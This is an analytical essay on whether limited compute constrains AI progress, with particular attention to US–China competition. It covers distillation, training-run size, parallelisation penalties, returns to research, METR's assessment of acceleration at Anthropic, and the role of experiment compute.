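A company can download a good model whose developer has published the weights, without carrying out a frontier training run itself. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

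Open weights help China's leading developers less than this suggests, because many of the best open models are their own. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Developers could also stop releasing open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta has backed away from the open models it once championed and that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

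Distillation can draw on closed models too, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers to train its own. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the stronger model can also clean training data and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The stronger model runs on the American company's chips, so a Chinese developer can save its own for other work.

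In September 2026 the NSA and two other US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

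China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

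The two governments disagree partly about law and conduct, but this section is concerned with how much compute distillation saves. The amounts of text are small. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The higher estimate is about 4 per cent of the 10 trillion tokens that Chan and colleagues assume for OpenAI each day.

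DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, into smaller models. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, one with 7 billion scored 49.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Savings on a narrow skill can be much larger. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert also finds that the benefits are very uneven, and largest where a developer has no training process of its own for a skill.

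Distillation doesn't replace the developer's own reinforcement learning either. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start, and that the large gains come from learning by trial and error afterwards. This learning takes many rollouts, and so a lot of inference.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers it the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS points out that no outsider has the materials to do that.

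Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete shortcut, because the thief would have the model itself rather than an imitation. The known cases fall short of that. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can make a training run more efficient, but whoever has them still has to do the run.

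With any of these shortcuts, compute for running the model remains scarce. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, describes compute as scarce in China even though Chinese models are catching up. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

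A company could also keep its best model to itself. Outsiders could not then distil or download it, so they would have to steal it or train a comparable model themselves. This is quite likely to matter for automated research, where a model can be very valuable to its developer even without customers.

### Can China match a single run?

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas argues that the largest training run matters most. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The gap in computing power is wider still, because American chips are faster on average. But Harithas considers the national totals irrelevant, because he thinks China needs only to gather enough chips for one company to match the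 leading American run.

The largest training run would need only a small part of China's projected stock of chips. The largest American training cluster Harithas mentions, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips, roughly 2 per cent of that stock. A cluster of 500,000 would take 11 per cent. China might not need them all in one place, since its developers reportedly already train models across several data centres. Harithas thinks doing this well requires technical breakthroughs, however.

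Having enough chips for a large training run is easier than using them together in one. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. China's chips are also divided among many companies. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown somewhat.

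Harithas himself expects the strategy to fail eventually. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and he cites forecasts that a frontier run could take millions by 2030. A run that took 3 million would use about two thirds of China's projected 2025 stock. At that scale, limiting total chips also limits the largest run, so controls on quantity would make sense under either view.

His argument for the near term has a different problem. It doesn't cover what happens after the model is finished. He compares China's position to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many weapons as its opponent. The comparison works if China only needs one model as good as America's. But if the model is mainly used for AI research, the two countries would start with equally good AI researchers, and the United States would have at least three times as much compute to run them and test their ideas.

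### When the run stops being the limit

When the aim is a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to do most AI research, the compute needed for the training run is a threshold. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly, by about fourfold a year for a GPT-4-level model according to the Forethought essay. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips one year might need the equivalent of 25,000 the next. Part of the fall comes from better chips, so a country that can't buy them gains less. Even so, an actor that misses the threshold this year may well pass it soon afterwards, and its progress then depends on how much compute it has for running copies of the model and experiments.

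The largest training run remains a constraint if each new generation of models is much better at research and rivals can't copy it. Suppose the leader has three times its rival's compute and both run the same model. The leader then trains a successor with ten times the training compute and keeps it private. Based on the GPQA Diamond figures, the rival needs four or five times as much inference to get the same result from its older model, so a threefold disadvantage becomes 12- to 15-fold. On problems where extra tokens no longer help the older model, more chips won't close the gap, and the rival has to train a better model itself or wait until it can copy one.

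OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about two years before Harithas expects training runs to use millions of chips. If OpenAI meets that target, China may still be able to gather enough chips to match a leading run when automated research begins, and its shortage of total compute would hurt it sooner than any limit on the size of a single run.

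## How much progress more AI researchers bring

The argument's third premise is that adding AI researchers would noticeably speed up research. If it didn't, a shortage of chips to run them would matter little. Chan and colleagues support the premise by imagining AI research with a tenth of today's staff. But going from thousands of researchers to millions is a much bigger change, and each additional researcher will probably contribute less than the one before.

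### Many researchers or fast ones

A researcher who becomes ten times faster does ten times as much work. Ten researchers at the old speed usually achieve less than that, because they repeat some of one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. This loss is the parallelisation penalty. An exponent, λ (lambda), gives its size:

pace of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

With λ = 1 there is no penalty, so the pace of progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers raise the pace about 3.2-fold (10^0.5), and a hundred times as many raise it tenfold. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones, roughly a thousandfold increase, would raise the pace only about 32-fold.

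The choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones also depends on the exponent λ. In the extreme example from Dean's forecast, copies ran 30 times faster, but the company could run only 1/440 as many. Extra speed carries no penalty, so the fast arrangement is better if 30 is more than 440^λ, which is true when λ is below about 0.56. His more moderate plan made copies five times faster and cut their number to about a sixth, which is better when λ is below about 0.92. Even a slight penalty on running more copies therefore makes some extra speed worthwhile. These calculations ignore the time copies spend waiting for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

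Duplicated work is the simplest cause of the penalty. A second, identical robot factory doubles output, but a second research team that rediscovers the first team's algorithm adds almost nothing. Another cause is that some steps have to follow others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises Trammell's July 2026 paper on the subject, *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*.

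AI researchers also can't avoid this by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test. Researchers therefore have to choose each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. A million copies of an AI researcher would also have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

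A fixed exponent implies that a large enough workforce could reach any pace of progress. Trammell finds this implausible and adds a ceiling. In his model, the useful amount of research at any moment is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current "parallelization technology" can use. This is his term for the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. Above the ceiling, more copies add nothing until the tools improve.

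Progress after automation then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress still hold. If they lag behind the workforce but improve faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

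AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell thinks the ceiling could jump when AIs replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

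Trammell gives no estimate of the ceiling and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Until someone does this at scale, a λ of 0.5 is only illustrative.

### When better software means more researchers

Even with a heavy penalty, progress could accelerate without any new chips, because AI researchers can find ways to run more copies of themselves. Chan and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

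yearly improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the research workforce, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are λ ÷ β. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each doubling of quality takes less time than the last. If r is 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, and if r is below 1, it falls over time. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

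In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimate for language models is about 1.9, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimates are about 1.3 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and 1.2 for the remaining subfield (0.38 to 2.71). Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

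They measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who published in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress, while a broad one includes people who didn't. A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

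Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out better tools for agents and improvements made after pre-training. They also measure how efficiently developers train models, while the number of researcher copies depends on how efficiently the models run.

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress, and round up to nine doublings:

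4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Within about a year and a half, then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation includes no parallelisation penalty. With λ = 1.40, ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. That is hard to believe, and the estimate of λ may partly reflect the growth of compute. If r stays the same but λ is 0.5, β falls to 0.36 and each doubling takes about 91 per cent as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 44 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the penalty strongly affects how long a given speed-up takes.

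Chan and colleagues also leave out limits on experiments and data, which could slow progress. On the other hand, they start from today's pace, so they don't count any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a human staff of thousands.

### Tasks that resist automation

If people still have to do part of the research, that part may limit the overall pace. Thomas Kwa of METR describes the strictest case, in which faster coding can't make up for slow work of other kinds. If coding initially took half of researchers' time, no speed-up in coding could more than double their output. Similarly, if AI could do 90 per cent of the work, output could rise at most tenfold, and running more copies wouldn't raise that limit. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and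 how strong the bottlenecks are.

Chan and colleagues reply that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, because the share left to people keeps shrinking. They base this on a theoretical model by Tom Davidson and others in which AI improves both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

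Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more exact version of the reply. His model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Compute here means only inference compute for running AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do.

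The limit that human tasks impose depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, as in Kwa's strict case. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. If L is the human workforce and α is the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited copies can't raise research capacity above

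L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)).

With σ = 0.61, this limit is about six times the capacity of the human staff alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. His formula for total capacity also gives the benefit of ten times more copies at each stage of automation:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity with 1,000 AI researchers per human | Capacity with 10,000 per human | Gain from ten times more copies |
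|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1% |
| 90% | 207 | 315 | 1.5-fold |
| 99% | 960 | 7,800 | 8-fold |

Capacity is measured in multiples of what the human staff could do alone. When half the tasks still need people, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival has almost no advantage. When 99 per cent of tasks are automated, it can do eight times as much research as its rival, although with a λ of 0.5 it would progress only about 2.9 times as fast. The third premise is therefore weak in a half-automated laboratory and much stronger in one where people do very little.

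### Cheaper models or more capable ones

In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If models only come to need less compute, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If models only become able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both have to be above 1.

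For efficiency, he pools four estimates and concludes that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of compute each year. Over recent years, research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07,

so efficiency only just passes the test.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above 1.

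All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented it in 37 per cent, and slow capability gains alone in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of the runs. On these estimates, progress is limited more by the difficulty of running capable models on less compute than by the difficulty of making them able to do more tasks.

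This supports the claim, because more chips and more efficient models have the same immediate effect of letting an actor run more researcher copies. At Tadepalli's rate, doubling the stock of chips has the same effect as about nine months of efficiency gains. But estimates of that rate vary enormously. One, based on the falling price of running open models and adjusted for better hardware, implies that efficiency more than triples each year. Another, which counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 9 per cent a year.

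The capability estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. Tadepalli's model treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work, so it leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human, and it never reaches full automation.

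The model can't show that the strong form of the claim is true, because it leaves out experiment compute and training compute, the main factors other than inference compute that could be the limit. It also assumes that returns measured with human workforces will hold for enormous numbers of AI researchers, which they won't if Trammell's ceiling exists.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has produced the most direct evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly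 for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index's growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

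When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Part of the measured speed-up could also come from the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than from automated research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models, and METR's baseline period includes both kinds.

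METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

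Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial concern, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the main conclusion or the 80 per cent figure.

The published evidence also can't separate the effect of more researcher copies from the effect of better ones. Over the year, Anthropic's staff received better models and gave them much more of the work, and the single company-wide growth rate combines both changes. To separate them, Anthropic would have to vary the number of copies while keeping the model the same, much as Trammell proposes. The redacted material might include such a test, but the public findings don't.

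Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. She reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if training compute didn't speed up, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software progress also depends on experiments, so if labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour's contribution must rise by the square of that speedup, or about four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

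A tenfold uplift is equivalent to each researcher working ten times faster, not to Anthropic having ten times as many researchers. With λ = 0.5, the company would need a hundred times as many people to get the same effect, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough. OpenAI's agents worked only about three hours for every human hour. If Anthropic's ratio is similar, a tenfold uplift would require each agent-hour to produce considerably more than a human hour, which suggests that numbers alone can't explain the gain. So far, the evidence favours fast and capable AI researchers more clearly than large numbers of them.

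The share of the acceleration due to AI is in dispute. In his November reply to METR, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. When he accounts for that extra compute, AI's share falls from 80 per cent to less than half.

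## Experiments as the rival limit

If extra chips for testing ideas explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, automated researchers may add little without them. This is the most serious objection to the strong form of the claim. An automated researcher can propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it usually takes a trial run, so experiment compute may become the limit long before research labour does.

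OpenAI's own figures fit the objection. In August 2026, its number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The number rose with the use of coding agents, although OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Agents apparently increase both the supply of researchers and the demand for experiments. The figures don't show whether the agents or the additional chips made the extra experiments possible.

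### Easy and hard substitutes

Suppose a team of ten researchers with 100 chips finds ten improvements a month. The company then hires ten more researchers and takes away half the chips. If researchers are a good substitute for chips, the larger team can still find ten improvements a month by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are a poor substitute, each improvement needs ten chips for a month however clever the team is, and the twenty researchers find only five.

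The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli applied to research tasks, puts a number on this. Here it describes how easily research labour makes up for experiment compute. With equal weight on the two inputs, the standard formula is

research effort = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where C is experiment compute and L is research labour. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L.) The table starts from C = L = 1 and adds researchers without adding chips:

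| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1, and research effort then has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, adding researchers can at most double research effort. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a big enough workforce can make up for any shortage of chips. The strong form of the claim requires σ to be above 1, or at least the ceiling to be far off.

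### What companies' past choices suggest

A company's spending gives a clue to σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. That means four times as much at σ = 2, about 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5, and no change at σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this pattern at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job adverts, the price of compute from chip rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI.

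In the baseline version, research effort depends on labour and the raw amount of research compute. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee.

Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models:

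near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute.

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial a thousandth the size of a frontier training run is informative enough, x is 1,000, and a company with as much research compute as training compute can run 1,000 such trials. If its next frontier run is ten times larger, each trial must be ten times larger too, so the same research compute allows only 100. By this measure, experiments became more expensive over the decade even though computation became cheaper, because frontier runs grew so quickly. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

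Whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires the returns to research effort, r, to exceed 1, as in Chan and colleagues' model. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2, slightly more than the central estimate of 1.9 for language models. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because then a human staff of constant size could set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

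Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their near-frontier version, the number of experiments therefore never changes. That version also has training compute on both sides of the regression, so its very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it. They warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

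The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the baseline is above it. The near-frontier estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check.

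The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, yet developers already extrapolate from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation. That possibility matters because Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. If a large AI workforce could find out how to learn from trials a tenth of the size, its labour would yield more experiments from the same compute, and the near-frontier version would overstate the bottleneck.

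### How much compute past discoveries needed

The history of AI research offers a more direct test. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

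Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Capping each project at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping each at the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2.

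Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. If that were right, it would count against both forms of the claim, because even an actor with few chips could keep up in research.

But his figures leave out most of the compute that research uses. They cover only published experiments, which excludes the failed ideas that came before and often the later work of checking that a method still helps at large scale. They also leave out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pre-training. Researchers don't know in advance which idea will succeed, so they need more chips than the successful experiment alone uses. Small experiments also add up across a large workforce. A million researcher copies with eight H100s each would need 8 million H100s, which is most of what Dean thought the world had in March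 2025.

The trend in Barnett's data also bears on Whitfill and Wu's question. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Over a longer period, the compute for training notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At those rates, a tenfold larger training run goes with experiments roughly four times larger. Experiments have therefore grown along with frontier training runs, but less than proportionally, so the truth may lie between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. This evidence is only suggestive, since researchers may have run bigger experiments because they had more chips, not because they needed to. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

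### Copies and experiments as separate inputs

Cunningham and colleagues model human researchers, inference compute for running AI researchers, and experiment compute as separate inputs. Either kind of compute could hold back progress if it grew too slowly. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, describes their earlier findings on substitution as inconclusive.

The model gives a simple way to judge the strong form. If a company minimises its costs, a small percentage increase in any input raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of research spending. Suppose a company spends 5 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers and 60 per cent on experiments. Running 10 per cent more copies of the AI researchers then raises research effort by about 0.5 per cent, while 10 per cent more experiment compute raises it by about 6 per cent. These estimates hold only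 for small changes, and only if the company has judged the value of each input correctly.

Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the inference share, but they did find one clue. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over six months as a share of its research compute. Since the share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The current share remains uncertain and could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

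The inference share also affects whether better models can speed up the development of even better ones. By the paper's rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents seems to be about 9 per cent, based on spreading Anthropic engineers' reported fourfold productivity gain over 16 points of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, but that the effect of each point is increasing.

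In their model, better AI researchers raise research effort in proportion to inference's share of research spending. If each point on the index is worth 30 per cent more copies, the most favourable estimate they cite, inference would have to take about half of that spending for the gain to reach 15 per cent. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more copies, the least favourable estimate, even spending the whole budget on inference would fall just short. A company that spends most of its money on experiments and staff is therefore far from the threshold, unless better models also make its experiments more productive.

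The paper describes another limit that adding researchers cannot remove. It cites estimates that new pre-training methods have cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the best new methods work well only in large models, a company could accumulate good ideas without having the training compute to use them. However, researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected a growing supply of chips, in which case they might find different methods if that supply stopped growing.

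Companies could measure σ themselves by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No leading company is publicly known to have done either.

### How companies divide their chips

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* shows what a company might do if experiments became the main constraint. The table gives his shares of the leading company's compute:

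| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In Dean's forecast, the share of compute for experiments rises almost sixfold between 2026 and late 2027, while the share for running AI researchers hardly changes. He keeps the second share small because a larger one would produce too much research labour and leave too little compute for its experiments. Of the 15 million H100-equivalents he gives the company, about 5 million go to experiments. That is nearly 9 for each of his 600,000 copies, compared with about 1.5 to run each copy. He labels this part of the forecast a best guess. It also assumes that experiments are scarce, so it isn't independent evidence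 that they are.

Companies' actual use of compute supports his view that experiments are important, and his starting estimate may even be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite the underlying estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

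Different definitions explain part of the difference from Dean's 4 per cent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count everything before the final run, including synthetic data and models that a company trains but never releases. Dean counts synthetic data separately and probably puts unreleased models under training. But his figures for experiments and synthetic data add up to only 24 per cent of the company's compute in 2024, well below the majority Epoch AI reports.

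The figures for 2025 are less detailed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which summarises the same Epoch AI data, gives $6.8 billion for all of Anthropic's compute, so research and development took about 60 per cent of compute spending. At Z.ai, compute for research and development was 58 per cent of all spending in the first half of the year, the highest share of the three companies in the data.

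Final training runs still take only a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu. Epoch AI infers from this that smaller developers can't avoid compute-heavy experiments by copying the leaders.

No one has published how any leading company's compute in 2026 is split between experiments and AI researchers, but we can roughly estimate the split for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI has 2,000 research staff who average $3,000 of inference every day of the year, which is between its figures for its median and heaviest users, their agents would use about $2.2 billion of inference at customer prices, or 4 per cent of the total. The staff number and the average are guesses, and customer prices are presumably higher than OpenAI's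 own costs. But usage would have to be five times as high to reach even 20 per cent, so AI researchers probably still use a small share of the company's compute.

The share could be small even if extra copies are useful. Agents only recently became good enough to do much of the research, and companies may still be working out how to use them. The 100-fold rise suggests that OpenAI wants many more of them.

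### When thinking replaces an experiment

The main reply to the objection is that a good researcher needs fewer experiments. A researcher who thinks for longer can predict some results without running the experiment, stop a hopeless experiment early, or learn more from the data already collected. If AI researchers can do this, a company can use inference compute to make up for a lack of experiment compute.

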